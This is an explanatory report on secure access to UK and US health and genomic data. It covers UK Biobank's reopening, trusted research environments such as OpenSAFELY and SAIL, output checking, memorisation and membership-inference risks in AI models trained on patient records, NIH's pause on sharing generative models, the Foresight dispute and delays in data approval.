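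In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out how custodians should make genomic data available to approved users. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the guidance centres on the Five Safes. Matt Westmore, head of the Health Research Authority, called the guidance an important step in strengthening confidence. Its effect will depend on whether anyone checks compliance, since UK Biobank already said it followed the Five Safes when the data went on sale.

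### The phased reopening

In early June Collins, in *A message for researchers*, promised a detailed timetable within the month. The plan that followed was to reopen in phases from September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* gave three conditions:

- Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, with an airlock for everything leaving it and similar controls on uploads from untrusted sources.
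- The government departments and public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied with its security.
- Each project and institution had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of data from finished projects.

The last condition gives UK Biobank leverage over the institutions that had not confirmed deletion despite its reminders. A university now has to provide any missing confirmation before it can use the platform again, so its current researchers have a reason to press former colleagues to say whether they deleted the data.

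Researchers will have less access than before. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, wrote that they could not download any results at first. A manual checking service with "only limited capacity" would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. A doctoral student could therefore finish an analysis but be unable to download a graph for a thesis. Collins extended all projects and computing credits by six months and warned that anyone who posted participant data on a public code site would face sanctions.

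The platform did not reopen in September. Users commenting under his announcement asked for news on 7 September and again a week later, when one asked whether they could at least continue analysing data without downloading results. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that on 22 October Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control the health data. According to the article, dated 13 November, UK Biobank would also review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions, and look more actively for violations. By then the closure had lasted longer than the six-month extension.

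SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, lists further security measures, including compulsory two-factor login, a 15-minute inactivity limit and restrictions on data transfers. Two-factor login was already compulsory, according to DNAnexus. The time limit makes it harder to use a computer that a colleague has left logged in, but it does little to stop people from lending their accounts. The main protection against that is still the check on outgoing files.

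Some researchers will remain without access after the platform reopens. According to SC Media, Collins said that most had deleted data as required, but that UK Biobank was still barring some who had not removed participant data from their private code repositories. The four hospitals' bans were also in force when the committee reported in June.

The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice dated 26 November for a users' meeting on 16 December. It describes the dataset as "reopening" and announces a talk by a UK Biobank training officer on the staged return. The notice doesn't show whether anyone at Manchester could already log in, so it is unclear whether access had resumed by December.

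## Trusted research environments: OpenSAFELY and the SAIL Databank

UK Biobank kept its original files on one platform but let researchers export altered copies without review. In a complete trusted research environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that a reviewer has approved. Because the custodian never hands over copies of the data, it doesn't need to recall any when a project ends. The SAIL Databank in Wales lets approved researchers view de-identified records on a remote desktop. OpenSAFELY, which runs analyses on the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England, goes further and does not let researchers see the patient records.

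### Why the NHS moved towards closed environments

In 2013, and again in 2021, the NHS planned to collect the coded GP records of nearly everyone in England and pass them to approved users with the names removed. Doctors, patients and privacy campaigners objected, and both plans stalled. In *Better, Broader, Safer*, a review for the Health Secretary, Goldacre and Morley (2022) wrote that about three million patients had opted out of sharing by the end of 2021, which they thought was enough to make the data less useful.

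They criticized the NHS for relying too heavily on de-identification and contracts. The risk that somebody will identify a patient's record grows as a dataset covers more of the population and more people use it. Contracts also cause delay, because the officials who must approve each release worry about what will happen to the data and become cautious. Frustrated researchers then abandon projects.

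Goldacre and Morley therefore expected closed environments to make access faster as well as safer. An official has less to fear from a mistaken approval when the data stay in place and the system records what users do. The Office for National Statistics had worked this way for two decades. After the 2021 plan stalled, the government promised that researchers could use detailed national GP data only inside a trusted research environment.

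### How OpenSAFELY runs an analysis

OpenSAFELY began during the COVID-19 pandemic. The first wave was over before any cases appeared in the NHS's usual research extracts. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, which Goldacre directs, leads the software's development. The software runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two largest suppliers of electronic health records to the NHS, so nobody has to move the records.

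Suppose a researcher wants to use OpenSAFELY to find out how many people with diabetes went without a blood sugar test during the pandemic. She needs approval from NHS England, which is legally responsible for the service, and from a research ethics committee. She also takes training in spotting results that could identify someone.

She first lists the codes that GPs use to record diabetes and the blood test. She then writes a query in ehrQL, a language the OpenSAFELY team created for health records, to build a table with each patient's age, date of diagnosis and date of latest test. She runs the query on dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records but describe invented people, such as a 64-year-old man diagnosed in 2011 and last tested in 2019. She writes the statistical analysis in a standard language such as R, Python or Stata, and tests it on the dummy data too.

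When the whole program runs without errors, the researcher submits it as a job. The system packs the code into a container, a bundle that behaves the same way on any computer, then sends it to the data centre and runs it on the real records. A public website logs who requested the job, when, and what each part of it does.

Her results stay inside the secure environment. To see them, she logs in to a remote desktop and opens Airlock, a web application described in the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025). Airlock restricts very large files and certain file types. If the numbers look wrong, she reads the error logs, corrects the code on her own computer and submits another job. When she is satisfied, she requests the release of the files she needs.

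Researchers using OpenSAFELY may keep some code private while they develop an analysis, but they must publish all of it with their results. If they abandon the project, they must still publish the code within 12 months of running it on real records.

NIH depends on researchers to report what they did with its data, and outsiders questioned Bryan Pesta's project only after his paper appeared. OpenSAFELY keeps a record that doesn't depend on researchers' honesty, so if a researcher asked for variables that her approved project didn't need, her code would show it. OpenSAFELY's team writes that the public can therefore be confident that researchers have used the data only for approved purposes. That claim is too strong, because somebody still has to read the code, and some of it may stay private for months.

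In principle, a dishonest user could also write code that copies a few patients' rows into a small table, then read them in Airlock. A limit on file size might not stop this, but the user could not browse the records freely, and the code would remain as evidence.

According to OpenSAFELY, the British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners and medConfidential all wrote to the Health Secretary in support of its design, although they had objected to previous plans for national GP data.

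### How SAIL differs

*A Profile of the SAIL Databank on the UK Secure Research Platform* describes SAIL as a national store of de-identified datasets, mainly about the population of Wales, for researchers anywhere in the world. An independent panel reviews every proposal. Each user submits a CV and proof of training in the safe use of data, then signs an access agreement (SAIL Databank's *Apply for SAIL Gateway User Access*). Users connect over an encrypted network with a password and a YubiKey, a small hardware key that they plug into their computer and touch (SAIL Databank's *Connecting to SAIL*).

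The researcher then sees an ordinary Windows desktop with the records for her project in a "view only" format. According to SAIL Databank's *Our services*, users can ask for other software if they hold a licence for it.

| | OpenSAFELY | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher sees | Dummy records, then tables and graphs of real results | De-identified records |
| Main contents | GP records in England | Linked health, social care, education and environmental data, mainly from Wales |
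| Tools | ehrQL, then R, Python or Stata | Windows desktop with standard tools and others on request |
| Who approves projects | NHS England | Independent review panel |

Seeing the records makes it easier to spot errors in messy data. Suppose one GP practice entered its blood sugar results in the unit used in the United States, so its patients' values appear about 18 times higher than everyone else's. A SAIL user who sorts the column will notice this at once. An OpenSAFELY user won't find it in the dummy data and must think to write code that checks for it. *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (RSE TRE Community, 2023) report a similar concern from a participant at a June 2023 meeting, that it is hard to know how accurate the clinical codes are.

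SAIL relies more than OpenSAFELY on its users being trustworthy, because a user working through its remote desktop could still recognise a neighbour in the records. SAIL's vetting, training and contract make this kind of snooping less likely, but not impossible. OpenSAFELY's team treats even de-identified records as potentially identifying, so it does not let researchers see them.

The difference between SAIL and OpenSAFELY would also matter if someone lent out an account, as researchers at two Chinese hospitals apparently did with UK Biobank accounts. Someone using a colleague's password and hardware key could read the records that SAIL had prepared for that colleague's project, but on OpenSAFELY they would see tables and graphs instead.

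### What output checkers look for

Results can also reveal private information about individuals. Suppose a researcher counts, by age group, the people in one town who tested positive for a sexually transmitted infection. Her research environment requires her to hide any count below ten, so she hides the count of 3 in the oldest group.

| Age | True count | First draft | Second count hidden | Groups merged | Rounded to nearest five |
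|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 12 | 12 | hidden | 12 | 10 |
| 40 to 59 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 to 79 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 (60 and over) | 15 |
| 80 and over | 3 | hidden | hidden | | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first draft of the table does not protect the people in the hidden group. The visible groups add up to 47 and the total is 50, so the hidden count must be 3. A care worker who knows two of the three could try to guess the third, and a second table might show that all three also had HIV.

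If the researcher hides the youngest group as well, a reader learns only that the two hidden counts add up to 15. Knowing the threshold doesn't help, because any two counts that add up to 15 include one below ten. She could instead merge the two oldest groups, but then she couldn't report separately on people over 80. If she rounds every number to the nearest five, subtraction gives 5, which could stand for anything from 3 to 7, but rounding changes a count this small by two-thirds.

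Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal private information together. Suppose a table shows 50 patients, of whom 12 went to hospital. A month later one patient opts out of research, and an updated table shows 49 patients, of whom 11 went to hospital. Anyone who knows who opted out can then work out that this person had been in hospital. A checker who sees only the second table cannot catch the problem. Graphs need checking too, since a scatter plot may have one dot for each patient.

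Researchers at OpenSAFELY apply such protections themselves before they ask for a release. They fill in a form that explains what each file shows and what they have done to make it safe. Two checkers, both experienced data scientists, then review every file. Checkers have included staff from Bristol University, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the Bennett Institute. All train with specialists at the University of the West of England and must pass an exam. They see the same results as the researcher, but not the patient records.

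According to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023), the checkers approve a file, approve it subject to a change, or reject it. They would probably send back the first draft above for a change. They would reject a file with results for individual GP practices, because OpenSAFELY's rules prohibit such results. A file leaves the environment only if both checkers have approved it.

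Most checks take less than 30 minutes, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), and the team has answered most requests in under seven days. Most of the wait is therefore for a checker to become free. UK Biobank's estimate of more than 80 full-time checkers suggests that the method would be hard to copy at a larger scale.

Most other British environments also check outputs by hand, according to the *HDRS digital ecosystem analysis*, an independent review by the innovation charity Nesta. Automated methods exist mainly in research projects, including methods for checking trained AI models, which are much harder to inspect than a table.

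### Coverage, cost and security record

OpenSAFELY reached more than 98% of English GP practices during the pandemic by working inside the suppliers' systems, but its legal basis then covered only research related to COVID-19. In 2025 the Health Secretary issued directions that allow research on any healthcare topic. According to Nesta, 92% of practices had signed up for this wider use by February 2026. As of January 2026, however, researchers could not use the records held by Optum, which OpenSAFELY had closed to research until the company and NHS England agreed on funding.

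SAIL covers Wales, which has about three million people, and some of SAIL's data go back at least 25 years. The databank doesn't yet take data directly from hospitals' systems. Its technical platform, SeRP, also hosts Northern Ireland's research environment and Dementias Platform UK, which has more than 100 datasets on 3.5 million people.

The full cost of either service is hard to establish. Nesta puts SeRP's technical team at 60 people, far more than it finds at most British data services. At an assumed £50,000 each, their salaries alone would come to £3 million a year. OpenSAFELY's costs are partly hidden because TPP and Optum have supplied infrastructure free of charge. The Optum closure shows the risk of depending on this. In his foreword to the review, Goldacre wrote that secure platforms could cost less than digitising a single hospital, but gave no figure there.

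Their security is also hard to compare with that of download schemes. NIH has published a list of violations that describes each case. OpenSAFELY's detailed account of its service gives no number of incidents, and its public log records how people used the data, not whether a released table ever identified someone. SAIL Databank's *Accessible worldwide* cites accreditation by the UK Statistics Authority and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Outsiders have therefore examined SAIL's controls, but these credentials don't show how often a control has failed. The case for these environments rests mostly on their design.

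Their design prevents the most common failure at UK Biobank, researchers accidentally posting downloaded files on public websites, but it does not prevent improper projects. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) describes a team that was training an AI model on patient records in NHS England's own environment when its project was paused for breaking the rules. The team had not yet asked to export any output, so the output checkers had nothing to review.

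### Tools, computing power and delay

Researchers using a trusted research environment are limited to the computers it provides. Nesta interviewed people at 36 organisations and found that some environments offer only a basic desktop with little memory, while others, mostly at universities, have clusters of powerful graphics processors. It found no evidence that any significant study of NHS data had run on the UK's supercomputers. Those machines cannot store sensitive data for the length of a project, and a scheme to connect them to trusted research environments is not yet in routine use.

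This complaint is strongest in medical imaging, where UK Biobank granted exemptions from using its own platform. But it concerns how much custodians spend on equipment, not closed environments themselves. Scotland's national environment, located beside a supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, offers researchers high-performance computers. The country's archive holds 57.3 million radiology studies.

Studying patients across several regions is also difficult, because England's regional environments are what Nesta calls "isolated islands", with no standard way to run an analysis across them. A team studying a disease with 40 patients in each region may need data from every region to find anything. One solution is federated analysis, which sends the same code to each environment and combines the results. OpenSAFELY's software works this way across its suppliers' data centres. Elsewhere in the UK,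 Nesta found mostly demonstration projects. An earlier attempt to connect Scotland's regional environments largely failed, so staff there still arrange cross-regional projects by hand.

OpenSAFELY requires more of its users than a remote desktop does, because they must learn ehrQL and the tools programmers use to track changes in code. The service pairs new users with an experienced researcher, and anyone can try the tutorial before applying. Nesta thinks the system can be quicker for people with strong technical skills, and suitable for those who don't need to see the data.

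Some researchers worry that others will take credit for code they have to publish. OpenSAFELY's team replies that people who build tools for a project should expect authorship, and that everyone gains from reusing earlier work. But according to notes from the June 2023 RSE TRE Community meeting, projects still rarely shared code with one another. Publishing the code does let outsiders check it.

Waiting for output checks need not hold up a researcher's analysis. An OpenSAFELY user can read her results in Airlock as soon as the job finishes, correct a mistake and run it again without involving a checker. She waits only for the files she wants to take out. Project approval usually takes much longer than an output check. SAIL Databank's *Apply to work with the data* gives about 12 weeks for a decision and warns that other data owners may need more time.

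### How many environments should there be?

Goldacre and Morley recommended no more than three national environments and "as few TREs as possible" overall. They argued that each new one repeats the same technical work and paperwork, puts sensitive data in another place, and gives another organisation power over who gets in. They also argued that because each environment prepares the data in its own way, code written for one will not work in another. They wanted more than one national environment because a single provider might abuse its monopoly or do a bad job.

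With fewer environments, the same money could pay for better software and more staff in each. Goldacre and Morley wanted all of them to share a common way of approving users, checking outputs and publishing logs. They warned the NHS against buying commercial systems that outsiders cannot inspect. They also proposed a faster approval process in return for better security.

Goldacre had a stake in this argument because his institute had built the kind of environment the review favoured. Yet he and Morley predicted most of the problems that Nesta reported four years later. Since 2022 England has funded eleven regional environments, which use different technology and cannot easily work together.

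But the regional approach has had some success. Environments that grew out of teaching hospitals, such as those in Oxford and Southampton, have close links to the hospitals' systems, and some hold scans or genomic data that national collections lack. The regional environments also have data-sharing agreements with more than a third of English GP practices. A system with only a few national platforms would still need people in each region to maintain those relationships.

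Nesta proposes keeping the existing environments and connecting them, with accreditation standards that cover ease of use and computing power as well as security. This is probably more realistic than closing most of them, but connecting eleven systems built in different ways will be expensive. Wellcome commissioned the review and is also paying for part of the national service that would connect the environments.

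### UK policy in 2026

The government and Wellcome have committed up to £600 million to that service, the Health Data Research Service, which is separate from the institute HDR UK. The OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) describes it as a government-owned company that will build on the NHS's network of secure data environments and give researchers a "single front door". A researcher who needs GP, hospital and genomic records would apply once instead of applying to each custodian, and the data would stay in secure environments.

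In January 2026, the government named Melanie Ivarsson, who led clinical trials of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, as chief executive of the Health Data Research Service. The announcement, *Healthcare innovator appointed to Health Data Research Service* (2026), said the service would start operating in December. In July, BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported that it had launched that month. The July date may refer to the company and the December date to its first services for researchers. According to NHS England's *Health Data Research Service*, those first services are due by the end of 2026 and the main ones will follow in stages.

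Older ways of sharing data are disappearing only gradually. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a GP database that covers about 30% of the UK population, has recently moved from releasing anonymised data to a trusted research environment. But according to Nesta, some researchers still receive records on their laptops straight from hospital or GP systems. Goldacre and Morley wanted the NHS to map all bulk exports of GP records and shut them down where possible, but only once the new environments met users' reasonable needs. Weak tools and slow computers in these environments therefore matter for privacy, because they give custodians a reason to keep the exports going.

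medConfidential supports closed environments but has doubts about the new service. Its funding lasts only five years, the campaigners note. In medConfidential's *HDRS could be good* (2026), they want it to refuse to process the records of anyone who has opted out of research, and expect the Department of Health to claim that decision for itself. A trusted research environment can keep those records from leaking, but that would not satisfy a patient who had asked for nobody to use them.

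## AI models trained on controlled data

OpenSAFELY's output checkers can usually judge a file by reading it. That does not work when a researcher wants to take out an AI model trained on patient records. The model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which the training software adjusts until the model predicts the records well. Nobody can tell by reading the weights which patients' details they contain. The weights can retain some of the records, in which case anyone who obtains the model also obtains part of the data.

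### How a model can retain records

A model memorises when it retains particular training records rather than general patterns. For example, a model might be trained to predict a patient's next diagnosis from the earlier ones. If it predicts kidney disease for many people with diabetes, it has learned a general pattern, and leaving any one patient out of the training data would hardly change the prediction. If it can complete a sequence of eleven unusual diagnoses only because one woman in the training data had all of them, it has memorised her record.

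Some simple models store training records by design. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a patient's outcome by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so the model file has to include that data. Neural networks can memorise records as a side effect of training, and they tend to memorise more when the network is large for the amount of data or when training passes over the same records many times.

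In an extraction attack, someone prompts a model and tries to recover training records from its answers. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes such an attack on models trained on DNA sequences. The attacker generates many continuations of the same prompt and keeps those that converge. Convergence alone is weak evidence of a leak, though, because most human DNA is the same in everyone.

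Membership inference starts from a record that the attacker already has, and the aim is to find out whether it was in the training data. Homer's test did this with a table of variant frequencies. For AI models, one of the best-known methods is the likelihood-ratio attack. The attacker trains comparison models with and without the record and measures how well each predicts it. If the target model gives the record a score *s*, the attacker calculates

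Λ = Pr(*s* | record in the training data) / Pr(*s* | record not in the training data)

and multiplies the prior odds of membership by Λ. If Λ is 10 and the odds were 1 to 50, they become 10 to 50, a probability of one in six. If the attacker already knew that half of a clinic's patients were in the data, the same score raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

Knowing that a person's records were used to train a model can reveal where they received care as well as a diagnosis, according to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). But an attacker must already know a good deal about the person to infer this, and the paper does not count every successful inference as a privacy risk. A model passes its test if no prompt that reveals membership in the training data uniquely identifies an individual. If a model is trained on nearly everyone in a country, an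 attacker learns almost nothing from membership, so the main danger is extraction of training data.

### What tests on health and genomic models have found

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), researchers tested a model that predicts the next event in an electronic health record (EHR), at three stages of its training. They gave it part of a patient's history and measured how well it reconstructed the rest. It did better with more of the history, but it did about as well for patients outside the training data as for those in it, so its success came mainly from general medical patterns. The researchers also found no excess disclosure of depression when they used prompts that matched only one patient's history.

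In their most sensitive test, the researchers planted artificial details, called canaries, in the training data. They assigned patients random labels unrelated to medicine, so the model could predict a label better than chance only by memorising it. They detected weak memorisation of the labels across the group as a whole.

A result like this can be real and still nearly useless to an attacker. In a hypothetical test with two possible labels and 10,000 patients, a model might give the right label 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, give or take about half a percentage point, so the model has clearly retained some information. But an attacker who used it to infer one patient's label would still have a 48% chance of being wrong.

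The audit found no reliable way to reconstruct a particular patient's record, which is reassuring about that model and the attacks the researchers tried. They caution that the canary result does not show that the original model leaks clinical information, and that nobody has yet systematically measured how canary memorisation changes with model size, data volume and training length.

Other work suggests that privacy risk depends heavily on the size and specialisation of the training data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) cites a large evaluation of ordinary language models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Membership inference barely beat random guessing when the training text was very large, but models fine-tuned on smaller, specialised datasets remained vulnerable. A lab that fine-tunes a public model on data from a few thousand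 patients with one disease is in the second situation.

Some of the reported vulnerability may come from how researchers test for it. If all the training records come from one hospital and all the comparison records from another, an attack can succeed by recognising the hospital. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* mentions evidence that such differences inflate the apparent success of attacks.

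*Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) tested whether attackers could tell if a person's data had been used to train a model that generates synthetic genetic mutation profiles. Such profiles give researchers realistic data that belong to no real person. An attack that combined the model's scores with genetic features of the profiles it generated succeeded more often on average than one that used the scores alone. Larger models were more vulnerable and showed high levels of memorisation. The training setup was modest, so these results do not show that a large model trained on far more genomes would behave the same way.

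The 2025 review *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* reports that membership inference has worked on clinical language models and that people with rare diseases faced a greater risk. An average across all patients can hide this difference, so a custodian who tests a model before release should assess the risk to the most unusual patients separately.

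### NIH's pause on sharing generative models

On 28 March 2025, while this evidence was still unsettled, NIH published *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice to everyone with access to its controlled genomic data. NIH considers a generative AI model that an approved user develops with these data, including its parameters, to be a "data derivative". NIH's data use agreement already restricts derivatives in much the same way as the data themselves.

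A user may share a model trained on controlled data only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH reminded users not to enter controlled data into public AI tools, because doing so passes the data to a third party.

Researchers may still train generative models if NIH has approved that use, but the notice is confusing on this point. NIH writes that sharing, retaining or training such models may risk disclosing controlled data and thus violates the agreement, but later in the notice it allows approved users to continue developing them.

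NIH gave its reasons two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). It warned that generative tools "may memorize and leak underlying data", which creates risks for participants when researchers keep or share the tools. NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause and promised guidance on how researchers could eventually retain and share models. It took comments until 16 July 2025 on how serious the risks were, which privacy techniques might reduce them and what other measures might help. The research NIH cited includes a 2023 paper on extracting training data from language models in commercial use.

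Under the pause, a lab that trains a model on dbGaP data to spot harmful variants can publish the model's accuracy but not its weights, so a scientist elsewhere who wants to check or improve the model has to get approval for the same data and train it again. NIH lets users renew an expiring project to continue using a model. This preserves useful work but also gives labs a reason to keep the underlying data longer.

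The notice covers only generative models, although other kinds can also leak information about their training data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* cites earlier work that tested membership inference on two kinds of non-generative model that predict a person's traits from their genes. A rule based on how much of its training data a model retains would fit the risk better than one based on whether it generates text or sequences, but NIH would have to agree on a test for retention.

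NIH took ten years to reopen most of the summary statistics it restricted after Homer's paper. Summary statistics were an easier case than neural networks, because a simple formula describes the risk of releasing them and nobody has a comparable formula for a neural network.

### Checking a model before it leaves

British researchers have tried to develop such tests for trusted research environments. The GRAIMATTER project published recommendations in 2022 on how custodians should handle requests to export trained models. It advised custodians to consider the problem when a project begins, because the choice of method largely determines the risk. For example, a nearest-neighbour model is a poor choice if researchers want to export it.

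SACRO, a later project, built software to help output checkers. Its tools for AI models run simulated attacks, including membership inference, while the model is still inside the environment, and give the checker a report. They can also warn researchers who choose training settings likely to cause memorisation. The tests belong inside the environment because the tester needs the training records and similar records that the model has never processed.

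Simulated attacks can show that a model leaks but not that it is safe, because someone may later invent a better attack. They can also require a lot of computation, since a likelihood-ratio attack may need dozens of comparison models. Training that many is easy if each takes a minute but impractical if each takes a month on a cluster of graphics processors.

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on what an attack can reveal, instead of testing for leaks. The formula given earlier applies to training if *M* is the training procedure and the result is the finished set of weights. No attack on the weights can then multiply the odds that someone's record was in the data by more than e^ε. With ε at 1 the limit is about 2.7, but with ε at 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is very little protection. The noise usually makes a model less accurate, so developers are tempted to choose a large ε. In the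 experiments on synthetic mutation profiles, differential privacy made the models more useful as well as harder to attack, probably because it stopped them from fitting a small dataset too closely. Custodians can't count on the same gain in usefulness with larger datasets.

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participant-level data to reproduce those data. The committee gives no measurements, and the health-record audit found no reliable reconstruction, so it may be too pessimistic about some models. It wants a faster review of the problem and research on protections such as differential privacy. The concern also affects the design of UK Biobank's airlock, because software that searches outgoing files for rows of participants would not detect data memorised in a model's weights.

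medConfidential would avoid the problem by never letting the model out. The campaigners argue that researchers can test a model for clinical safety inside the environment and export only what they have learned from it, for example that a drug works better for certain kinds of patient. A checker can read such a finding and other scientists can challenge it, whereas nobody can do that with a multi-gigabyte file that may include patient data. The argument is convincing when the aim is a scientific finding. It works less well for a tool that is supposed to warn a doctor about the patient in front of her, because either the model has to go to the hospital or the patient's record has to go to the model.

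### Foresight

Foresight was the model that NHS England stopped work on in its own environment. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it to predict a patient's next medical event from the previous ones, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word (NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*). *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that they used Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. The training data were de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, with some eight billion events, or about 140 per person.

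The researchers hoped Foresight would identify groups at high risk of events such as heart attacks early enough for the NHS to intervene. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described the safeguards when the pilot became public in May 2025. The work was limited to COVID-19 research, and the data and the model would stay under the NHS's control.

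The strongest objection was about permission. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that GPs had supplied some of the records for COVID-19 research, and that the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it about their use to train an AI model. RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure the data weren't "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). NHS England paused the project in early June.

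Ball also reported a concern about re-identification, which is reasonable because a sequence of 140 dated events will rarely match more than one person. But the model was still inside the environment, so outsiders could not prompt it.

The COVID-19 limit was hard to reconcile with NHS England's publicity, since its *Foresight AI case study* describes a system to predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that could cover almost any illness since 2020. In a complaint to the ICO, medConfidential (2025) pointed out that NHS England's public register of data uses had only one relevant line, from 2020, three years before Foresight began.

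medConfidential later gave its own account of the result in *The Adolescent Health Study*, an article that is openly hostile to the project's leaders. It says the ICO found that NHS England, and not HDR UK, was the legal controller of the data, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. In September 2025 the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), so outsiders cannot easily check how it reached its view.

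The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to a passage quoted by medConfidential, by the time of the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had begun to evaluate predictions of COVID-19 outcomes. medConfidential takes the lack of exported results as proof that no checked evidence supported the claims made in the publicity. That seems fair for claims about what the model had already demonstrated, but not for stated hopes. More than a year after the pause, NHS England had still not let the project resume.

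Eight other projects that used the same data went to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data after the dispute. The group advised NHS England to make sure each application was transparent about any plan to create a data model. According to medConfidential, Foresight never went to the group, so nobody knows whether it would have passed.

### Control after training

Because Foresight was inside NHS England's environment, NHS England could stop the work by cutting off the researchers' access. NIH cannot do the same with a model on a university's computers, so it has to rely on the university to delete the weights.

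Keeping a model inside a secure environment still leaves some risk if people outside can query it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* explains that many membership inference attacks use only a model's outputs. A custodian that runs the model can log queries, limit how many each person sends and shut the model off, but it can no longer do any of this once it releases the weights.

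The closed environment also didn't resolve the GPs' objection, which was to the training itself. By the time NHS England acted, the researchers had already trained a model on the full dataset. A custodian can delete a patient's row from a table, but the dependable way to remove the patient from a model is to retrain it without that row. Before training starts, the committee approving a project therefore has to decide what the model is for, where its weights will stay and who may query it.

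## How long approval takes, what it costs researchers, and attempts to shorten it

Each question a committee has to settle can lengthen a researcher's wait, but committees cause only part of the delay, often a small part. A researcher must also find the right dataset, get her university to approve the request, agree a contract and prepare the files. Since January 2025, anyone making or renewing a request for NIH's controlled data has also needed computers that meet a government security standard.

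### A search for children's tumours

*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account from a researcher's side. The team belongs to the Treehouse Childhood Cancer Initiative at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which compares a sick child's tumour with those of thousands of other patients to help inform treatment. It uses RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is. Childhood cancers are rare, so the team needs samples from as many studies as possible. Public repositories supplied 11,239 of the 11,485 samples in its collection.

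Once the team had identified a dataset, it needed five to six months on average to get access and prepare the data for research. The application alone took two to three months if it was straightforward and up to six if it was complicated. These averages come from one team's experience with 23 datasets, and Learned and colleagues do not report a time for each dataset.

Some of the worst delays were unrelated to the team's trustworthiness. The team learned from one paper of a study in the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), Europe's counterpart to dbGaP, which contained four datasets with cryptic names. The team asked the paper's author which one held the RNA data, applied for that dataset and got permission a few months later. The files contained whole genomes instead. The RNA data were in another, mislabeled dataset, so the team had to apply again.

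The committee could not have prevented this, because it judges the applicant's purpose, not the contents of the files. EGA usually shows only a title and a brief summary before approval, whereas dbGaP lists the samples and many technical details. A researcher using EGA may therefore have to complete the whole approval process before learning whether the data are useful. Twelve of the team's 23 datasets came from EGA.

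In other cases the data were not available to apply for. One research group had forgotten to submit its RNA data, and in at least four more cases the data described in a paper were missing when the team first looked. The team also spent five months searching for one dataset and writing to its owners before learning that they would release it only with a second paper, which appeared two years after the first.

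The law and commercial platforms added further delays. Colleagues in Canada believed that the USA Patriot Act barred them from letting the team download raw files to California. Approval took more than six months and required new agreements and the consent of the Canadian finance ministry. St. Jude, an American children's hospital, refused a request in January 2018 because it was about to put the data on a cloud platform. The platform opened in April, but it still did not have the data in March 2019.

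For another group of St. Jude datasets, the team waited 12 months for access through the same platform. The first estimate for analysing just under 900 samples was more than $50,000, or about $55 a sample, but the company that ran the platform later agreed to a lower price. With a closed platform, the custodian doesn't have to release copies of the data, but researchers may have to pay for every analysis.

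After getting the data, the team spent about 350 hours between June 2016 and August 2018 downloading and processing more than 166 samples whose quality was too poor to use. Most agreements lasted a year from the date of approval, so each dataset had its own deadline for reports and renewal. One consortium wanted notice of any personnel change within 30 days. A Canadian cancer agency wanted to see manuscripts 30 days before submission, and St. Jude wanted papers within 30 days of publication.

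Learned and colleagues want archives to publish standard descriptions of their data, including the type of sequencing and the size of the files, before anyone applies. They also want common contract terms, fixed reporting dates and lighter rules for data that are hard to trace back to a person, such as gene activity in a tumour. They accept that better descriptions would mean more work for the scientists who deposit data, which funders would have to pay for.

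### Comparing the waiting times

Figures from other archives and custodians vary widely, partly because they are measured between different start and end points. A 2017 entry in NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009) gives the average NIH committee review time as two weeks, counted from when the university's signing official approves the request. The dbGaP users surveyed in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reported the total time from application to receiving data, including the time the signing official took.

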